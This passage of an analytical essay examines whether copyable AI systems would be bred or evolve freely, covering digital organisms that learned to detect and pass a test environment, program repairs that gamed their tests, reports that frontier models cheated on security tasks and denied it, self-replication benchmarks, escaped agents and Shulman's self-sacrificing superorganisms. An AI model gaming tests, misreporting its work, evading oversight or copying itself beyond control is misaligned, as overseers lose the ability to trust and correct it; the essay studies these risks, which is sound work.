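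Whether emulations would be domesticated depends on who owned them. A firm that owned mind A's saved states and decided when to start each instance would be a breeder, and might well prefer the edited version that argues less. Hanson's lawyers decide for themselves whether to make copies, with plenty of foresight about their own careers. But nobody controls the reproduction of lawyers as a whole, so by this test they would never have been domesticated.

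### Markets with many breeders

Hendrycks thinks competition leaves developers little real choice about what to breed. Boudry and Friederich reply that a competitive market can also select for safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators enforce standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had predicted that competition between operators would erode standards.

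Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. Regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand deep learning systems. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI harder to regulate but don't give selfish systems an advantage, since people would still test the systems and choose between them.

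Markets select for what buyers want and can see, which is another problem with the airline comparison. Airline passengers want safety because they could die in a crash, and crashes are impossible to miss. The customer of an AI agent, however, may profit when the agent cheats somebody else, and a successful deception may never be discovered.

Boudry quotes and answers another objection from Müller and his co-authors. Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public, so nobody has central control over the copying. Some users will select for virality or for evading filters, and others for the ability to attack computers. The three researchers wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding has rarely had central control either. Countless people, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without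 coordinating. He also thinks varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all evolve in the same direction.

That reply works well where people's preferences vary, but not for traits that nearly everyone rewards, perhaps without meaning to, such as being persuasive or hard to stop using. Boudry compares this kind of harm to that from cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He is right that the companies' desire for profit, not blind evolution, explains the design. But that explanation did not make cigarettes less harmful to smokers, and it would do little to reduce the harm from AI systems that had become addictive in the same way.

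The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result on coding problems. Getting better at writing code also makes the agents better at improving themselves. Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has offspring. This makes the process breeding, even though the breeders no longer design the agents.

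### Going feral

This assumes that people keep control of copying. Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, they would have *gone feral*, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. The two philosophers accept that many generations of natural selection among such copies would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote a story by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about a "Robotic Park", a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build their offspring.

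Even if AI systems escaped human control, a capable one could plan its successors as carefully as any breeder, so selection would not have to be blind. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent system would leave its own evolution to chance. This is plausible if there is only one such system. If there were many, each making its own plans, the ones that planned to make the most copies would still become the most common, much as in Hanson's story of the lawyers.

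Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A commenter on his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI systems might start out fairly tame for the same reason. But computer viruses are not a very reassuring precedent, because most don't mutate, so defenders have had little practice against programs that evolve.

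### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry prompted an exchange of letters in the same journal. In "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but argued that they had overstated how close it was. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stood by their warning that even breeding could go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their *phenotype* (their outward traits and behaviour).

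Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders were in the same position. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics or embryology. His earlier paper with Friederich makes the same comparison, but adds that some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeding by phenotype therefore works, but it occasionally does unexpected harm. Breeders could tolerate that harm because a bad potato is quickly detected and poisons only a few people. Dogs also have little idea that a breeder is assessing them, so they behave much the same at other times.

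Boudry also disputes the claim by Müller and his co-authors that breeding AI systems for intelligence will make them harder to control. His counterexample is chess programs, which now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. But he and Friederich explain in their own paper why chess programs are a special case. A chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich also say that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that know these things, because such systems will be more powerful.

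Boudry's deeper objection is that current AI systems have no interests to pursue selfishly. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but he thinks we can still call it deception because the genes for those wings become more common when the trick works. The genes have "interests" in the sense that their own future is at stake. In Boudry's view, a language model that gives a deceptive answer has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. It produces the appearance of deception because it learned from human text, just as it can produce declarations of love. Without what he calls "a feedback loop of differential replication", there is no *locus of interest*, meaning nothing whose survival the deception could serve.

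This seems right about a single conversation, since an instance that fools a user doesn't get copied more often as a result. Over a longer period the claim is less secure, because developers watch how a model behaves and decide whether to keep, retrain or withdraw it. Boudry relied on this in his earlier essay when he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness, since AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later releases. But if getting caught makes a model less likely to propagate, then not getting caught helps it propagate. So there is a feedback loop, though it is slow and runs through human decisions. It would affect the propagation of the weights or the lineage, not of the running instance. Nobody has shown that deceptive models have beaten honest ones over many generations, which Boudry would require before calling the process Darwinian.

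The two sides disagree less about policy. Boudry rejects the precautionary principle, which he thinks ignores the benefits of new technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, one of the measures Müller and his co-authors most want.

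### Breeding for the test

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers who studied the evolution of EQU in Avida, once tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). He wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and faster copying would have confused the results. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

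Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the real population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

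Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where an AI system's selfishness came from, because a system that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish. But Ofria's organisms evolved concealment without having goals or any idea that they were being tested, because he kept deleting the fast copiers that failed to conceal their speed. Deception can therefore evolve without a selfish mind to start it, though it does need many generations and a test that stays beatable. Ofria's organisms also copied themselves, whereas a developer can decide whether to start each new instance of an AI system.

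A breeder with full control over copying still has to decide what to copy, and can only go by what the tests measure. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which evolved systems scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. One researcher wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software, was given a program that sorted numbers and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with files containing the right answers. One program deleted the files, so it and its rivals got perfect scores.

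The researchers noticed these failures and fixed most of them by changing the test, which supports the comparison with breeding. But they could see straight away that a creature was falling over instead of walking, while somebody choosing between AI systems may have only the score. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This doesn't show that the models evolved to cheat, but a developer who keeps the model with the best score could be keeping the one that cheats most effectively.

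### AI systems that copy themselves

The analogy with breeding depends on who controls copying, so it matters whether AI systems can copy themselves without help. The AI Security Institute measures this with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, starting copies on other computers, and keeping them running. In the first round of tests, the five leading models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

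By the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at getting money and computing power but still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found that several of the necessary skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. *SOCK* (2025), a self-replication benchmark, tested eight leading models and recorded 26 successes in 40 combinations of model and task.

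A model that could do every RepliBench task might still fail to replicate, because the benchmark tests the steps separately. It might also never try. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that the institute had found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This seems to conflict with the unprompted copying that Müller and his co-authors cite, unless the two groups mean different things by "spontaneously". The institute's figures are about a year old, and the more recent experiment on copying through security flaws suggests the later steps are becoming easier too.

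A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but an agent can break out without reproducing, and one successful copy would not make a population.

A population can sustain itself only if copies last long enough to make further copies. Suppose each escaped copy makes, on average, half a new copy before somebody shuts it down. A hundred escaped copies will lead to 50 more, then 25, and the outbreak will end after about 200 copies in total. If each one makes 1.5 copies instead, the tenth generation will have more than 5,700 members. Staying on a machine, which the tested models had difficulty doing, therefore matters as much as getting onto one.

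Even a growing population might not evolve. If all the copies stayed identical, it would be like an outbreak of an ordinary computer virus, which is one of Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases. Rana and Singh list five properties for regulators to check: whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its changes persist and pass to later copies, whether it has a source of variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to outside computers and services. An AI system could vary without changes to its weights. Rana and Singh point to a recent agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory as it runs. If escaped copies carried such changes with them, those whose changes best helped them avoid shutdown would leave the most descendants. RepliBench covers the first and last properties fairly well, but it was designed to test whether models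 can replicate. A test for evolution would have to follow the copies for several generations.

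## The case that selection acts on groups of copies

In Hanson's story of the lawyers, every copy looks after its own interests, even against other copies of the same person. A worker honeybee, by contrast, usually helps to raise her mother's offspring instead of laying her own eggs, and colonies whose workers do this well start more new colonies. If copies of one mind cooperated as closely as bees in a hive, selection might act mainly on groups of copies.

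### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition between emulations would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, usually by agreeing to be deleted.

People work much better at some times than at others, because fatigue, boredom and distractions slow them down and they have to sleep. An operator who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that saved state, let it finish and then delete it, which would free the hardware for another fresh copy. If the task needed background knowledge, one copy could learn it first, and the operator would save a new state from that copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold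 on tasks that take less than about an hour. For example, an emulation that works 10 hours a day at an average of 60% of its best speed does a quarter of the work that a continuous supply of fresh copies could do on the same hardware.

Fresh copies raise output only once, but better training could keep raising it. An operator could try different teaching methods on a million copies, test the copies, start the next round from the best and delete the others. The operator could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If each round raised productivity by 5%, it would double in about 14 rounds. Some methods would work only on the mind the operator developed them for, so rivals could not simply adopt them.

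Trials like these could also produce emulations that their owner can trust. All copies from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so the owner can test some of them exhaustively, put them in staged situations, inspect their software as it runs, and apply the results to the rest. The copies' values might still drift apart as their experiences differed. Members of a superorganism would prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time, and the owner would replace them with fresh copies from the tested state. Any number of copies could then rely on one another without contracts or courts.

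Shulman combined these advantages with Hanson's wage argument, in which cheap copying pushes pay down to the cost of hardware. A small difference in productivity then determines which emulations can pay for their hardware. Suppose hardware rents for $10 an hour, and a self-concerned emulation earns $10 an hour while a member of a superorganism earns $12. If superorganisms bid the rent up to $11, they still make a dollar an hour on every instance, but the self-concerned emulation loses a dollar an hour and soon has to stop running. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

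Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their own improvements, because their members want the group to profit and would limit their own copying. A company that spent heavily on training a better emulation would lose most of the profit if the emulation copied itself freely or somebody pirated it. Patents and copyright might help, but labour would be such a large part of business costs that the temptation to pirate emulations would be enormous.

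A country could ban all this, but Shulman thought the ban might not last. If the economy of a more permissive country doubled every few weeks, others would have to follow it or fall under its influence. He also imagined a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Self-concerned individuals would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism might attack anyway, because it could replace its lost members from saved states as soon as it had built new hardware. This is a stronger reason to think superorganisms could be dangerous neighbours than to think they would win, since both sides might have them. Shulman thought that a singleton, a global authority able to control reproduction, could prevent the whole process.

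### Who would agree to deletion

Few people today would agree to die at the end of each working day. A few would be enough, as with Hanson's lawyers, because operators would choose to copy them. He suggested that many might hold something like the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of survival. Parfit argued that what matters when we care about our own future is *Relation R*, meaning psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, rather than being the very same person. *Connectedness* means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast or carrying out a plan made last week. *Continuity* means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 who remembers nothing from the age of 5 is still continuous with that child if strong links joined each day of her life to the next.

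Parfit's best-known example is a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who cares only about Relation R need not mind the trip. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

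Deletion is harder to accept than teletransportation. A teletransported traveller remembers everything up to departure. But if an operator starts an instance at nine and deletes it at five, nobody will remember its day. The instance that replaces it is more like its twin than its future self. Shulman acknowledged that the survey did not cover this case. He thought that people who care about psychological similarity might still take the loss as calmly as Hanson's emulations do. That is plausible for a copy that has run for an hour, but much less so for one that has run for ten years and made friends of its own.

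Parfit's view would make Shulman's argument easier to accept, but so would other beliefs. A soldier who would die for her country might do so millions of times if other copies could carry on her projects. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences might agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more good.

Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. Suppose mind A is about to become two instances, B and C, and cares about both equally. If B and C each cared only about itself, one might harm the other, so A would want to train them, before the split, to care about each other.

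AI companies can start and close chatbot instances without this kind of consent. Every company can do this, so it doesn't give one lineage an advantage over another. Willingness would start to matter if AI systems could resist deletion, or if the law let them refuse it.

### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

Selection can favour self-sacrifice even in organisms that have no views about survival. The biologist Hamilton (1964) explained this with *inclusive fitness*, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, in proportion to how closely related they are. In symbols, his rule for kin selection is that helping can spread if

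r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is one-half for full siblings and one-eighth for cousins.

Suppose one instance of mind A can give its hardware to another. The donor would then leave one fewer copy, and the recipient would leave 1.5 more. If the two were only as related as siblings, the recipient's gain would count for 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than the donor's loss of 1, so selection would oppose the sacrifice. A cousin would have to gain more than eight copies to make up for the loss of one. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so the gain counts in full, and selection favours the sacrifice whenever the recipient's gain (b) is greater than the donor's loss (c), as it is here.

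Copies stay related even after their lives diverge, because relatedness doesn't depend on shared memories. Platt and Bever, in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, define it as the statistical association among the genes of interacting individuals. The relevant gene is the one that causes helping, and its equivalent in a copyable mind is whatever heritable part makes the mind willing to help. Suppose half the minds in a population are helpers. If helpers meet other helpers half the time, as they would by chance, relatedness is 0. If they meet them three-quarters of the time, it is 0.5, and if they always meet them, it is 1.

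Mind A's first instance spent months on contract law while its third did routine work, but their relatedness for willingness to help was still 1 if both kept that trait from A and would pass it on to their copies. If the operator's edit to the second instance had also removed this willingness, that instance would have accepted the others' help and given none in return, despite sharing nearly all their memories. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, notes that kinship is only one of the associations that can enter Hamilton's rule. Two AI models from different companies could therefore count as related for helping if somebody had given both the same heritable disposition to help each other.

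Relatedness can thus differ from Parfit's Relation R. After ten years of separate lives, two copies might have few direct psychological connections, yet their relatedness for helping could still be 1. Selection could then favour sacrifices that neither copy would easily accept on Parfit's grounds. Hamilton's rule can show which dispositions would spread, but a disposition must already exist in some copy before it can spread.

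### When copies compete with copies

The calculation for mind A assumed that the extra copies would displace unrelated minds. If they displace other copies of A instead, the gain can disappear.

Suppose two servers have room for ten instances each, and one is full of helpers and the other of non-helpers. Without any help, each instance would make two copies of itself and then shut down. Each helper gives up one of its copies, which lets the instances on its server make three more between them. The non-helpers therefore make 20 copies in total and the helpers make 40. If each server takes only copies made by its own instances, there will still be ten helpers and ten non-helpers. If all 60 copies compete equally for the 20 places, helpers will on average fill two-thirds of them, or about 13.

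Helpers do worse when the two types share a server. With five of each, help raises every instance's output by an average of 1.5 copies, but helping reduces each helper's own output by one copy. Helpers therefore make 2.5 copies each, while non-helpers make 3.5, and the helpers' share of the server falls from 50% to about 42%.

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed how exactly the gain can cancel. In his model, each patch of land has room for N breeding females. Some of their offspring move to distant patches, and the rest stay and compete for places at home. Staying makes neighbours more closely related, which favours helping, but it also means that the extra offspring crowd out relatives. For asexual organisms, whose offspring are exact genetic copies, the effect of helping on the helper's inclusive fitness is

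−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

R is the average relatedness between a mother and the offspring born on her patch, and s is the chance that an offspring stays. The last term accounts for the relatives who lose their places. A fraction s of the extra offspring stay, and a fraction s of those they displace were also born on the patch.

With two females to a patch and half of all offspring staying, R is 4/7. If helping costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 1.9, the first two terms add up to about +0.09, which favours helping, but the last term is about −0.13, so the total is negative. Taylor proved that, for any patch size and any rate of movement, helping spreads only if b/N is greater than c. Since b/N is the helper's own share of the benefit, she must gain from helping even when benefits to her neighbours are ignored.

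Fig wasps are an extreme example of local competition. In some species, wingless males mate only with females in the fig where they grew up, so all their rivals are in the same fig. Males of some species have jaws that can tear off a rival's head. *Cooperation and competition between relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) explains why relatedness doesn't make the males less violent. Any mating that one male gives up goes to a relative at the expense of another, equally close relative. Across species, there was no significant link between the rivals' relatedness and the severity of their injuries. *Spite and the scale of competition* (Gardner and West) argues that local competition can even favour spite, which is behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient.

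*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) reconciles these results with Hamilton's rule by measuring relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. By that measure, an instance is unrelated to a nearly identical copy if the instance's other competitors resemble it just as closely.

Platt and Bever argue that cooperation evolves more easily when it raises the number of individuals that a place can support, or when individuals compete over a wider area than the one in which they help each other. They describe an experiment in which some bacteria released a substance that helped their neighbours collect iron. These bacteria became more common when groups competed with one another, but not when bacteria competed only within their own group.

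Shulman's superorganisms mostly satisfy this condition, because they use their extra earnings to rent hardware that other lineages would otherwise have used. His argument is weaker inside a firm that gives each lineage a fixed number of machines. It also weakens as a lineage takes over a market, because its copies then compete mostly with one another, and a selfish variant could spread among them. Replacing working copies with new ones made from a tested saved state would help prevent this, because a copy that turned selfish at work would be deleted before anyone copied it.

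### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He separated the general claim that evolution leads to superorganisms from the narrower claim that emulations could form them easily, and doubted both.

His general objection is that larger groups find it harder to share values. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a species, and a team shares them more fully than a nation. Shared values also do not guarantee coordination. Two copies of an engineer could agree about everything and still overwrite each other's work because neither knew what the other was doing.

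Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that one could store and copy separately. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with skills and habits. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing those changes could take a lot of work.

Hanson then considered a superorganism that avoids this problem by making all its short-lived copies from one central version. He thought it would lose a lot of innovation. If one copy becomes an excellent lawyer and another an excellent engineer, there may be no way to merge them into a mind with both sets of skills. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

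This objection applies to Shulman's plan to delete copies before their values diverge, because deletion also destroys what they have learned. But Shulman allowed operators to save new states after a copy had learned something useful. A superorganism could keep one saved state for law and another for engineering, and test the loyalty of each. Checking their values would take the effort Hanson described, and that effort would grow with the number of specialities.

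Hanson also doubted that testing could produce much more loyalty without side effects. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so he expected any further increase to impair something else, such as mental agility. This argument is less convincing because, apart from identical twins, the people in those teams shared at most about half of their genes through recent common descent. Natural selection therefore did little to favor the degree of loyalty that is possible among exact copies. Human loyalty may be limited because more of it brought no reproductive advantage, rather than because it would have damaged the mind.

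Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the productivity gains Shulman wanted. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Selection would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same rights within a lineage would take little extra effort.

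Contracts could probably cover the peak-state copies and many of the training trials. An unwilling copy might still try to escape when its hour ended, so somebody would have to enforce an enormous number of very short contracts. A group of willing members would avoid that expense. Contracts also don't remove the advantage in war, because self-concerned emulations would hardly agree to a 90% chance of death.

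In an addendum, Hanson conceded that workers trained for the same range of tasks would often be copies of one emulation, and so would coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason to expect this on larger scales, and wrote that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". His reply therefore mainly challenges the idea that superorganisms would keep growing until a few of them dominated the world. It is a weaker objection to the idea that copies on a team would trust one another more than strangers do, and such teams could still compete as groups.

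### When a group counts as an individual

Even a group whose members cooperate perfectly may not be an individual in the evolutionary sense. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey applies Lewontin's conditions to groups. To qualify as individuals, groups have to differ from one another, leave offspring groups, and pass on their traits to those offspring. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions. A new colony comes from an existing one and resembles it, and some colonies leave more descendants than others.

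Biologists call the origin of such a group a *transition in individuality*, which is a major transition in the stricter sense. In a *fraternal* transition, the members are of the same kind, like the cells that first stuck together to form animals. In an *egalitarian* transition, different kinds of organism join, as in the origin of complex cells. In both kinds of transition, the members largely stop reproducing independently. Cancer can result when a cell starts doing so again.

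Selection between groups requires groups that already reproduce, so it can't explain how groups start reproducing. Rainey thinks the environment can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls *ecological scaffolding*. For example, bacteria might grow in mats around the reeds in a pond. When a mat grows heavy and collapses, cells from a surviving mat drift over to the empty reed and form a new mat. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from, so mats have parents and offspring even though the bacteria haven't evolved any way to make mats reproduce.

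Rainey describes an experiment that imposed this kind of reproduction on mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely by the end of 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green, selection between the mixtures overcame selection within them, and both colours survived.

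A firm could do the same with teams of AI instances. It could keep each team on a separate server and regularly start two new teams from each of the most successful ones. The teams would begin to evolve as units, whether or not any instance cared about its team.

By Rainey's standard, Shulman's superorganism is not automatically an individual, because Shulman defined it only by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves. A lineage that fills more and more servers may just be growing rather than reproducing, depending on how one counts instances. It would clearly reproduce if it founded separate organisations that resembled it, differed slightly from one another and competed. That would be a fraternal transition. The saved states would correspond to the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and the working instances to the rest of the body. Rainey considers a transition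 to beehive-like societies highly improbable for humans, but ordinary humans cannot make exact copies of themselves, so that judgement may not apply to copyable minds.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might together become a new evolutionary individual. In a passage quoted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI system embedded throughout society that advises people, learns from them and shapes what they do. It would not copy itself, but it might modify its own code. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. The institute lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partners,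 and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

These signs show dependence, which is not enough for a transition in individuality. People also depend on electricity, but humans and power stations do not reproduce as a unit. If a single AI system served the whole world, there would also be no rival combinations for selection to act on. Bownds reads the proposal as describing competition between combinations of cultures and AI, which would provide at least some variation.

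Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that an AI system that merely persists can change how humans evolve, but holds that a human–AI combination has to reproduce before it fully counts as an individual. His main point is that the parts of a new individual can arise within a lineage, as its products or tools, rather than having to begin as independent organisms. He calls this an *autogenic* transition. People may fail to notice such a transition because they still think of the new part as a tool.

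Most things that a lineage produces never become part of a new individual. A duplicated gene usually remains part of the same organism, and language has changed human evolution but still depends on people to pass it on. Sometimes a product breaks away, as in Tasmanian devils, where a cancer that began in one animal's cells now spreads between animals and evolves as its own lineage. For an autogenic transition, the new part would have to stay, and parents would have to pass it reliably to their offspring.

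Rainey describes two ways this could happen with AI. AI systems might first reproduce by themselves, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear, and later form stable partnerships with humans. Alternatively, society might give every child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used. The child would inherit a combination of human and AI traits, and successful combinations would leave more descendants. But such a combination need not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation an evolutionary individual would need to become a cognitive one.

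Businesses could become units of selection faster than families could. They vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Somebody could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a similar company. Competition would favour the companies that reproduced most reliably, and they might prefer staff who followed the AI system's instructions.

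The people and the AI system in Rainey's company would lack the relatedness that holds a group of identical copies together. Copies of one mind have a relatedness of 1 for any disposition they all keep, so selection can favour sacrifice between them from the start, provided they are not competing only with one another. In the company, the interests of the people and the AI system would align only as far as each needed the other to reproduce, and either might do better by leaving.

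They would also have different roles. Any copy in Shulman's superorganism could in principle replace any other, but the partners in an egalitarian transition need not end up equal. When two microbes formed the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they built the AI.

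## The case that exact copying can stop or steer evolution

Natural selection, breeding and competition between groups all act on differences between minds. If an operator copies a mind exactly and prevents the copies from changing, no new differences arise for these processes to act on. Some writers conclude that whoever controls the copying can choose whether copyable minds evolve.

Others think nobody could opt out of evolution. Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation", because he thought competition for limited resources always creates selection pressure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the amount of pressure matters, and that it could be close to zero for machines that copy themselves with digital accuracy.

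### Detecting and correcting errors

Suppose a saved state of A takes up 10 trillion bits, and the computer miscopies one bit in every 10^15. The expected number of errors per copy is 10^13 × 10^−15 = 0.01, so about 99 copies in 100 are perfect before anybody checks them.

The computer can catch a faulty copy with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and makes another. A random error has about one chance in 4 billion of leaving a 32-bit checksum unchanged, so only about one in 430 billion copies would be faulty and go undetected.

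A checksum can reveal damage but not repair it. Repairs require redundancy, such as three copies that the computer compares bit by bit, keeping the majority value. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority value would be wrong for roughly 30 of A's 10 trillion bits. With five copies, the expected number falls to 0.0001. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains that the chance of random damage changing the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. *Error-correcting codes* do the same job with much less storage, by adding a few calculated bits to the file instead of duplicating all of it.

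Redundancy can protect a running mind too. Several machines carry out each step of the computation, and the most common result goes into the next step. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long computations are practical.

All these methods assume that errors are mostly independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre damages every bit there at once, so the operator has to keep copies in different places. Separating the copies does not help if a bug in the copying software puts the same mistake into all five, because the majority vote will then keep it.

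### The error threshold

Cells also repair copying errors, but natural selection has to remove the harmful ones that remain. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that this reliance on selection limits how much information a population can preserve.

Imagine a population of molecules, each a string of N symbols, with an error rate of μ per symbol. One sequence makes σ times as many copies as any of its mutants. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − μ)^N, or roughly e^(−μN). The best sequence survives only if its perfect copies can keep pace with the mutants, which requires σe^(−μN) to be greater than 1. The longest sequence that selection can maintain is therefore

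N_max ≈ ln σ / μ

The *error threshold* is the error rate above which a sequence of a given length cannot survive, because mutants accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

This is a serious puzzle for the origin of life, because the first replicating molecules had no repair enzymes. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls even a 1% error rate optimistic for them, and that rate allows only about 100 symbols, enough to encode a protein of 33 amino acids. The simple formula treats every mutation as harmful. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends it to include harmless ones. If half of all mutations are harmless, the limit roughly doubles, but it disappears only if every mutation is harmless.

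For mind A, μ is 10^−15. If A made just 1% more copies than its mutants, selection could maintain about 10 trillion bits, which is all of A, without any checking. But checking also removes the need for selection. Eigen's molecules keep their sequence only while it outcompetes the mutants, whereas a computer can compare a file with a record regardless of how well the mind performs. An operator can therefore preserve a mind that nobody wants to run or that would lose to all its rivals.

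### Selection without new variation

Yudkowsky's list of what evolution needs to build complex adaptations is stricter than Lewontin's conditions. Differences in traits and in reproduction must be large, and the traits must stay correlated with reproduction and pass accurately down a long line of descendants. New individuals must also keep replacing a good part of the population. DNA is copied accurately enough for complex adaptations to evolve. A gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, and a second gene that depends on it can then evolve. Exactly copied minds would inherit traits even more accurately, but they would have hardly any new variation.

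Yudkowsky gave the example of nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the devices' instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole set. An error would then almost always produce a device that doesn't work, rather than one that works slightly differently.

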